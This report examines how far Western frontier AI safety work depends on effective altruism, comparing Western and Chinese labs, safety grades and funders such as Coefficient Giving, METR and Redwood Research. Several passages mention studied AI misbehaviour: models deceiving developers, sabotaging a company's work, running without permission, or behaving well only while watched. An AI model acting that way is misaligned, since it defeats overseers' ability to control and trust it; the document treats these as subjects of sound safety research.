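# How much Western frontier AI safety work depends on effective altruism

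## The claim and what it would take to test it

Frontier AI safety work tries to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI systems. It covers research, testing and policy on the danger that someone will use such a system to cause mass harm and the danger that people will lose control of one. Many of the organisations that do this work are American or British, and a good number of them have some tie to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. China has strong AI developers, but they publish much less about catastrophic risk, and the country's EA community is small. One possible explanation for the difference is that Chinese laboratories lack frontier safety work because China lacks effective altruists. That explanation depends on EA having produced the Western work.

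### Effective altruism, the rationalists and Open Philanthropy

EA's ideas trace back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries. The organisations came much later, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with the money they receive. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from around 2011. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI.

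The rationalist community is older than EA. It grew up online around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its offline centre is the San Francisco Bay Area. The two movements share many members and ideas, but plenty of rationalists do not call themselves effective altruists, and an effective altruist can give a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and have no interest in AI.

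Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the most important grantmaker for this question. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Since the edges of all this are blurry, any estimate of EA's share needs a definition, and two are useful. In the narrow sense, an organisation is EA-linked if Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving funds it, or if people who publicly identify with EA lead it. The broad sense adds:

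- Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving;
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors;
- the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaker of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange collapsed in 2022;
- rationalist organisations.

The narrow definition leaves out Yudkowsky, which is odd for a history of worrying about AI. The broad definition risks making the claim true by definition, because if "EA-linked" covers nearly everyone who worried early about AI catastrophe, EA-linked people must have started the field.

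### The gap between Chinese and Western developers

Frontier safety work differs from product safety work, which keeps a deployed model from producing offensive, unlawful or unreliable output. For example, stopping a chatbot from inventing legal citations is product safety work, while measuring whether it could talk a novice through making a pathogen is frontier safety work. Some techniques serve both, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals). The distinction matters in China because the word "safety" there often refers to the product kind, and to political content in particular. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, cites contacts close to the Chinese regulators who said that "safety" in China means, in practice, security and control of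 information.

Chinese developers trail the leading Western ones on frontier safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026 and a scale on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, and none of the three had published a frontier safety framework, the document in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Several Chinese companies signed frontier safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but none had fulfilled them by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as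 a matter of complying with rules and give little priority to loss of control. There are signs that Chinese companies are starting to take safety more seriously. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, and by December the columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judged that the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

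The gap in the same index is hard to explain by country. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral average 0.77, while the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The main gap is between three other Western developers and everyone else. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, an American AI podcast, formed a similar impression during two weeks in China in July 2026. In *Nathan Goes to China*, he argues that much of the reported difference between American and Chinese safeguards would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic.

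xAI hires from the same pool of American researchers as Anthropic does, and it got an F. So an EA community in the same country is plainly not enough. A defender of the claim can reply that what counts is EA ties inside the company, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the developers with such ties in their early history. That is a better claim than the original. But these three are also among the most capable developers in the world, and a table of nine grades cannot tell the effect of EA ties from the effect of being at the frontier.

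The index may also not be a neutral measure. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the index itself could fall under the broad definition, and it rewards forms of safety work that developed in the West, especially published frameworks. A Chinese company loses marks for leaving standards to the regulator, which the index calls "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems. The podcast host's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job. If he is right, some of the measured gap reflects who writes the rules, and less of it reflects a lack of concern than the grades suggest.

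### Who makes the claim

Nobody seems to defend the full version of the claim in print. Weaker versions circulate, mostly on English-language forums, where commenters contrast a large Western safety community with a tiny Chinese one and ask where the Chinese counterparts are of METR (a Californian organisation that tests AI models) or of the employees who have resigned from OpenAI over safety. These comments do not attribute the difference to the absence of EA. *dorms for ai safety*, by a writer who lives between London and Beijing, complains that China has no central place for people in the field to gather, like the hubs in London and San Francisco.

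A forum post from May 2023, also called *AI Safety in China*, describes the field there as "almost nonexistent" and guesses that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in it, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. This comes close to the claim that the field depends on EA, but in the post's view EA was also holding it back. The post recommends paying researchers well and cutting the association with EA, whose talk of altruism it says Chinese people distrust. The numbers are one person's guess, and a reader who replied attributed the shortage almost entirely to the language barrier.

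A detail in another 2023 post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, gives the claim more support. The author knew of only one group in China doing technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend). Its founder was paying for everything personally, after failing to work out how to get Western non-profit funding. A researcher in Berkeley with the same idea would have had access to several funders.

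The Cognitive Revolution comes closest to stating the claim in full. The host credits a few philanthropists, who backed a fringe idea when nobody else would, with "the whole of the AI safety community that we have today". He says China never had the chance to grow such organisations, because its non-profits need government approval and keep to conventional causes. EA is not part of his explanation, although the people he describes are recognisably effective altruists and rationalists. He also makes two points that count against the claim. Universities took up much of the work in China, faster in his view than American universities did. And he thinks Chinese interest in these problems was probably inevitable, because both countries are building essentially the same technology and will run into the same difficulties. If so, it is hard to see why Western researchers would not have become interested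 without EA.

### Three premises

Written out, the argument needs all of these:

1. Western frontier safety work depended on EA.
2. Without EA, nothing else in the West would have supplied that work.
3. China has neither EA nor anything that does the same job.

Even on the generous assumption that people with EA ties started every evaluator and every alignment team in the West, it does not follow that a lack of EA explains any shortage of safety work at Chinese laboratories. Without EA, computer scientists, insurers and governments might have built similar teams in the West two or three years later. The West would then still have frontier safety work today, and the lack of EA in China could not be what keeps Chinese laboratories from having it. Or EA may have been irreplaceable in the West, while universities and the state could play the same part in China. In that case, if Chinese laboratories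 still do little safety work, there must be another reason.

Several other explanations are possible. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. On that view, Chinese developers will worry once their systems are capable enough to give them cause. Some of the people whom Graylin and colleagues met blamed American limits on chip exports, which leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They may be right, but they also have an interest in seeing the limits lifted. Professional culture is another possibility. After visiting Chinese laboratories in 2026, the American researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer researchers there had developed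 opinions about the long-term social risks of their models, or a drive to influence them. Such questions struck them as "a category error". Lambert's observation fits the EA explanation best, since EA, among other things, gets engineers to take such questions personally, but it fits equally well with the idea that Chinese developers are still busy catching up.

The claim that China lacks a substitute is also open to doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the most vocal, two of whom run the main state-backed AI research laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Xi Jinping said on his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese papers on frontier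 safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to a count The Cognitive Revolution cites from a database in Beijing.

Most of those papers come from universities, though, and the claim is about laboratories that build and sell models. A professor's paper on deceptive AI does not oblige DeepSeek to test for deception. At the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University, the podcast host saw slides that named METR and other Western safety groups as inspiration. If EA money paid for some of the work that Chinese academics built on, EA helped to start Chinese safety research without any EA community in China. That would raise our estimate of EA's contribution to the field, but it would also refute the proposed explanation, because the Chinese researchers evidently managed with Western papers.

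### Three kinds of dependence

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "depended", which can have three meanings. It can refer to who started the work, to who pays for it and staffs it now, or to what would be missing or would have come later if EA had never existed. In this third, counterfactual sense, if *W* is the amount of frontier safety work in the West today and *W*₀ is the amount there would be without EA, the share that depends on EA is (*W* − *W*₀) / *W*. The explanation of the Chinese gap works only if this share is large. Only the counterfactual meaning includes the premise that nothing else would have supplied the work, so someone who argues from founders and grants to the Chinese gap has changed the meaning of "depended" along the way.

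EA's share of a field's funding can overstate or understate how much the field would have lost without EA. A funder who arrives early and pays for everything gives other donors a reason to stay away, so a field can get most of its money from EA and yet have lost little if EA had never existed. A small grant at the right moment can also start work that governments and companies later pay for in full, when the original donor no longer appears in the accounts.

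Questions about EA's role in the field's origin, its present support for the field, and what would have happened without it call for different evidence. Founders' biographies and first grants settle the first, and current accounts and staff lists settle the second. No document records what would have happened otherwise, so the third has to be studied through cases where EA had less influence: developers with few EA ties, scientists who came to the same worry independently, donors who funded the work for other reasons, and the pressure that customers, courts and regulators put on companies whatever their founders believe. These cases are imperfect substitutes for a world without EA, since almost everyone in the field has now read the same papers.

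An invented example shows how far the answers can spread. Fernhill is an external evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models from outside the companies that build them. It opened in 2021 with 1 million dollars, of which 200,000 came from Open Philanthropy and 800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 its budget is 10 million dollars:

- 3 million from Coefficient Giving;
- 2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
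- 1 million from Longview Philanthropy;
- 2.5 million in fees from AI developers;
- 1.5 million from a government contract.

The counterfactual scores depend on assumptions about what would happen without the funders. If we remove only Open Philanthropy, under both its names, we assume that the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers the missing 200,000 dollars, so Fernhill still opens on time. We also assume that other donors replace 2 million of the missing 3 million dollars in 2026, which leaves Fernhill with a budget of 9 million dollars, a loss of 10 per cent. If we remove every funder in the broad definition, we assume that Fernhill never opens, and that a university group begins the same tests in 2024 and spends 5 million dollars on them in 2026, half of what Fernhill would have spent.

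| Kind of dependence | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (share of founding money) | 20% | 100% |
| Present support (share of 2026 budget) | 30% | 60% |
| Counterfactual (share of 2026 spending lost) | 10% | 50%, and a three-year delay |

One writer could report that EA built Fernhill and another that EA accounts for a tenth of it, and both would be right. A third, who counted organisations rather than dollars, would classify Fernhill as wholly EA-linked, even in the narrow sense, because Coefficient Giving provides part of its funding.

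If we change only the assumption about the university group, so that it starts in 2022 and reaches 9 million dollars by 2026, the counterfactual loss drops from 50 per cent to 10 and the delay from three years to one. Fernhill's origin is still entirely EA-linked in the broad sense, as is 60 per cent of its budget, and its accounts are identical in both cases.

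## Three views of what effective altruism contributed

Opinions about what EA did for AI safety fall roughly into three groups. On the founding view, EA built the field when nobody else would, so Western laboratories would resemble Chinese ones without it. On the inevitability view, the work would have happened anyway, because capable models create hazards that companies, scientists and governments have to face. On the timing view, safety work would exist without EA but would have started later and would include less research on deception and loss of control. Some of EA's critics agree that the field depends on EA and see that dependence as the problem with the field.

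### The founding view

Scott Alexander, a blogger with ties to both EA and the rationalists, makes the boldest claim. His *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) states that EA "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing" until the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and hundreds of others, endorsed it. Among EA's achievements he lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which many consider the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. His evidence is about the people involved. At least two of the original paper's six authors, including the lead author, Paul Christiano, called themselves effective altruists, and the first raters were volunteers whom Christiano found among effective altruists and rationalists.

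Alexander counts something as an EA achievement if EA paid for it or effective altruists did the work. He also admits to conflating EA, rationalism and pessimism about AI. Showing that nobody else would have done the work requires a further argument.

Dylan Matthews supplies a good part of that argument. In 2015 he went to an EA conference, found that everyone was talking about AI, and wrote an article for Vox worrying that the movement was taking a wrong turn. He takes this back in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026). He had been sceptical partly because he thought that if AI was going to matter so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. "None of that was happening", he writes, and he now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. Buck Shlegeris, a software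 engineer he met at the conference, later founded Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety work. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest in the answer.

Universities seem to have been unwelcoming to alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The same article reports that American federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research.

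A few dozen people worked full time on catastrophic AI risk in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that came out of EA. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to advanced language models, but doubts that the field would have grown "nearly as much" without organised recruiting and training. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific recruiting or training project among the most important influences on their choice of path. The survey covered only people who joined the field, so it cannot show how many would have joined without such projects.

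If the founding view is right, then without EA, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have safety grades much like those of Meta, xAI and Mistral.

### The inevitability view

Henry, a reader who replied to Matthews, says he knows little about what AI safety researchers do, but he thinks there is a good argument that AI "would have evolved pretty similarly" without them. In his view, companies would have paid for much of this research anyway, because they want reliable products and their customers dislike black boxes. He also thinks the public didn't need EA to warn it about dangerous machines, because it had already seen *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

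The films are the weakest part of this. All three had been out for well over a decade by 2017, when the field still had only a few dozen people. The commercial argument is better, but it doesn't easily explain why companies differ so much, since every developer has customers who would rather not buy a black box. Another commenter ran a rough search for research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else, on almost any definition. As with the safety grades, however, the leaders in interpretability are also among the leaders in capability.

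Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the EA Forum, expects governments and the public to respond strongly to AI risk. He discussed this at length in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), and in April 2024 he summarized his view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*: "The default social response to AI will likely be strong". He listed this among the ideas that set him apart from most effective altruists and made him less inclined to support heavy regulation now. A reader who signs as JWS agreed, and suggested that people worried about AI had missed this because many Bay Area rationalists are libertarians, who expect governments to do nothing. If JWS is right, the same expectation would lead rationalists to give EA too much credit, because they would assume that whatever got done needed EA.

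The inevitability view is also consistent with most of Matthews's history. In 2015 no model could deceive its developers or break into a computer network, so insurers and safety regulators had nothing to examine. Unsurprisingly, the few people who worked on the problem then had unusual beliefs, but this doesn't show that only such people would work on it once those models existed.

### The timing view

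A former researcher at Giving What We Can, also replying under Matthews's post, concedes that some of the organisations, research and policy wins would have come about without EA, but adds that "happening earlier is still better". The commenter also points to better-staffed government AI safety institutes and external evaluators, and says that much of this relied on people willing to take worse-paid or less glamorous jobs. The commenter's best guess at something that would not exist without EA is Redwood's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

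People who hold this view have to discount EA's achievements by what would have happened anyway, as 80,000 Hours does in one example. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers rather than 1,000. The 10 per cent is an assumption that 80,000 Hours presents as cautious, and nobody has measured it.

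In a fast-growing field, even a short delay looks like heavy dependence. By the same organisation's figures, the number of full-time workers grew about thirtyfold in eight years, or a little over 50 per cent a year. If the field had grown the same way but two years later, its size in 2025 would have been 1/1.53², or 43 per cent, of what it actually was. With more than half of the work missing, an observer that year could easily have concluded that the field owed its existence to EA. But if the actual field then stopped growing, the delayed one would catch up within two years.

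A difference in the content of safety research might last longer. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on the donors in this area, describes their efforts as "unusually focused" on technical rather than social issues. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, consider EA a heavy influence on the direction of safety research and trace several of its technical problems to older philosophical ones. For example, they connect scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on superintelligence. A company worried about lawsuits would surely have tested its models for reliability and misuse, but it is less clear that it would have funded research on whether a model might behave well only while people are watching, especially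 before any model could do this.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Alexander lists RLHF among EA's achievements, but it is one of the main examples of harm in *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of posts by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. The series describes how alignment researchers helped advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and partly blames EA's style of reasoning. Effective altruists tend to defend a project by its expected consequences, and someone who badly wants to work on an exciting project can nearly always think of a future in which it helps.

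At OpenAI, people who cared about safety worked on RLHF. Some also worked on WebGPT, a model that browses the web, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT inherited code and techniques from this work, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has since argued that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT. The series disputes this, citing OpenAI's own finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger trained without it.

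The series complains that a community which set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that nobody held its leaders to account. It does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. One reader of the first post replied that capabilities were much easier to advance, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, any group that raised the alarm would have had the same effect. Another reader argued that Anthropic has done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have been at the frontier "by the time ai was this capable".

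The second reader makes the right comparison. If EA sped up AI, a world without EA would have weaker models in 2026 and less need for safety work. Comparing the two worlds in the same year would then exaggerate how much safety the world without EA lacked.

Not all critics of this kind think EA did more harm than good. Bensinger, who works in communications at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks EA's entanglement with Anthropic but says EA's net effect on AI risk is probably positive, though he is very uncertain. The forecaster Eli Lifland, commenting on a forum post by Pablo (2023) that links to Alexander's essay, agreed that EA had done some very good things but did not think the essay showed that EA was good for the world on balance. Whether EA did net good is a separate question from how much the field depends on it.

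### A closed community

Critics outside the movement more often complain that a small group has too much say over what counts as knowledge about AI. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made the fullest academic version of this complaint in a 2024 paper that grew out of research at Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP). They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and ask which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep it going. They examine four: online community-building through forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

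The practices reinforce one another. In a hypothetical example from Ahmed and colleagues, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. She never needs to meet anyone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Ahmed and colleagues worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused in this community, and that its members carry both into companies, universities and government.

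They regard EA's ideas as foundational to the field, so their account of its history is close to Alexander's. But they chose to study one community in depth and leave out parallel ones, so their paper cannot show whether another group would have done the work if EA had not. Later critics have adopted their description. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, cites the paper when describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking.

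Transformer found similar habits by talking to researchers. Authors must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Krueger once collected the reasons researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability to the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

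There is also a little quantitative evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break the central claim, and found none. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. The pilot has no comparison group, so it cannot show that alignment papers are any worse than other machine learning papers.

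The researchers reply, fairly, that academia shut them out first, and that they cannot wait for reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he thinks is like three years anywhere else. Insiders argue on forums that anyone can read, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The community is probably less closed than it was, but EA-aligned donors help to fund MATS, and more applicants do not make its funders more varied. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

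A related charge is ideological capture, meaning that rich people's beliefs decide which questions researchers ask. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit working on AI's present-day effects, says that EA and longtermism (the view that we should give great weight to people in the far future) receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The obvious reply to the charge is that the research needed funding and other funders were free to provide it.

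### The split between safety and ethics

If the community is closed, its members should mostly write papers with one another. Roytburg and Miller tested this by studying co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled each paper and each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

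In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same kind, far more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Five per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of same-kind collaborations to 90.7 per cent, so contact between the two sides depends on a few people.

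The split looks real, but it is weak evidence about EA. The study does not record whether authors have EA ties, and it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much EA-linked work first appears. It also counts 9,634 authors as pure safety, while 80,000 Hours estimates that there are about a thousand full-time workers. Most of the 9,634 had only one paper in the set, and many were presumably doing ordinary engineering research on robustness. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent were classed as mixed, which makes it unlikely that the two camps are completely separate.

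The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, once thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and sees the underlying difference as mostly one of emphasis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include both. On their definition, a good deal of AI safety never needed EA. But the comparison with China is about the narrower work on catastrophe, and a broader definition does not tell us who would have done that work without EA.

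### The charge from Washington

AlgorithmWatch thinks EA suits Silicon Valley. Many people in the Trump administration think it stirs up unfounded and exaggerated fears about AI, according to The Standard. Their main target is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but he has personal ties to it through GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, his former roommate, who married his sister Daniela. The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, quit Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views, and within days Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown.

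The charge and the founding view both trace the worry about AI to EA, so scientists who came to the worry independently would count against both. Matthews also partly answers the charge by saying that the people he dismissed in 2015 were right that AI would become enormously important. But he says they disagreed about how dangerous it would be, so their success as forecasters does not settle whether the fear is exaggerated. Who paid for the warnings does not matter much to that question either, because a warning from an EA-funded researcher may be true or false, and the way to find out is to test the models.

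### What each view predicts

All three views fit the early history, when EA-linked people did much of the work and hardly anyone else was interested. They differ on developers that never had many such people, the money that arrived after ChatGPT made AI a public issue, and China. A laboratory with few EA ties that studies deception in depth would be evidence against the founding view. One that tests carefully for bioweapons but ignores deception would fit the timing view best.

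| View | Laboratories with few EA ties | Funding after 2023 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding: nobody else would have done it | They do little beyond product safety, even when their models are among the most capable | EA-linked donors still pay for most of the work, and few others join unless EA-linked people persuade them | Companies do little frontier safety work, however capable their models become |
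| Inevitability: the work would have come anyway | They do about as much as EA-linked laboratories with equally capable models | Governments, companies and unconnected donors pay a growing share for reasons of their own | Companies take up the work as their models approach the frontier |
| Timing: later, and with different content | They test for misuse and reliability, and come late to deception and loss of control | New money arrives late and goes mainly to visible harms, while EA-linked donors still carry the work on deception | The work grows but trails the West by more than the gap in capability, with deception and loss of control coming last |

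## Who pays for external evaluators and nonprofit safety research

On the whole, EA-linked donors still pay for most of the safety work done outside the laboratories, which is consistent with the founding view. The main exception is METR, probably the best-known external evaluator, whose long list of named donors does not include Coefficient Giving.

### Coefficient Giving's share

The most useful recent figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the EA Forum in 2026. It estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about 400 million dollars to AI safety in 2025 and that seven other funders together gave about 150 million, which puts Coefficient's share at a little over 70 per cent. The broad definition also counts Longview Philanthropy (60 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (35 million), which raises the share to about 90 per cent.

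Coefficient's share is calculated from grants by eight funders, which leaves out governments, the laboratories' own safety teams and any donor the compiler missed. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to a smaller fund that then makes its own grants. The 400 million covers only Coefficient's public grants from two funds, one of which is for global catastrophic risks in general. The true share could therefore be higher or lower, but probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion. The share does seem to be falling. The same digest's projections for 2026 put it at about 56 per cent, mostly because Longview and the new OpenAI Foundation plan to give far more.

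Coefficient does not dispute its dominance. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), published a month before it changed its name, it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" but gave no percentage. It estimated that philanthropists spent 9 to 15 billion dollars on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies 450 to 750 million dollars for AI safety in 2024, which is at least consistent with the digest's figure of 550 million for 2025.

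Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding is much smaller if spending by companies and universities is counted. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, Stephen McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy spent 46 million dollars on AI safety in 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent 30 million. With the smaller donors he lists, Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic money comes to about 56 per cent. He also estimates that the safety teams at four AI companies cost about 32 million a year and that universities contributed about 11 million, which would lower the share to 37 per cent. His figure for the companies rests on guesses about team sizes, such as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic, and he thinks it is too low because it leaves out much of their spending on computing power. The companies have grown a great deal since then,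 so Open Philanthropy's share of all safety spending is presumably much smaller today.

Coefficient also influences money that it does not give, by advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Its chief executive reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) that funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of what it raised or directed in 2024 across all its causes. Coefficient's public database generally omits grants from these other funders, so a donor who looks independent on a charity's website may have been following Coefficient's advice.

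### METR

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2025 it published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. That month it also published a summary of its advice on how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. METR's later Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission.

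As of November 2026, METR credits the Audacious Project with its first funding on an institutional scale. Its other supporters include:

- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street;
- the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation;
- the UK government's AI Security Institute;
- pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors;
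- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends METR to its donors.

The Audacious Project is a group of large donors brought together by TED, the conference organisation. In October 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* says about $17 million of that was for METR. The donors it names include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of them EA-linked even in the broad sense. The Audacious Project also funded a team of Argentine forensic anthropologists and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation that year.

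METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use a significant amount of free model access from these companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

METR's published list, then, shows no funding that is EA-linked in the narrow sense. The list may be incomplete, since METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality rules can cover funding. But in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reported at the end of 2024 that METR had not received Open Philanthropy money recently. In the broad sense METR is clearly EA-linked, because Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support it. The list gives no amounts, so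 outsiders cannot tell how much of METR's budget these two funders cover.

METR's origins are closer to EA than its current funding is. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded and Open Philanthropy funded. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the team 325,000 dollars in 2023. The Audacious money, about fifty times as much, came the next year, when METR was already testing OpenAI's models. Mainstream philanthropists were evidently willing to fund an evaluator with a record, but it is much less clear whether they would have funded METR before it had one, as Tallinn's fund did.

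METR still has some ties to effective altruism. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, is now on its technical staff. Audacious funded METR's share of Canary, but RAND, its partner on the project, received narrow EA money. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for its part in September 2025, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026).

### Redwood Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI

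Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind much of the work on AI control, depends on Coefficient much more directly. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million in 2021, when Redwood was new, and another $10.7 million in 2022 to cover 18 months. More recently, Redwood has been running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given to Redwood. Coefficient points out that the UK AI Security Institute now does similar research, so this work no longer relies on one nonprofit. Still, it is hard to see who else would have paid for it in 2021.

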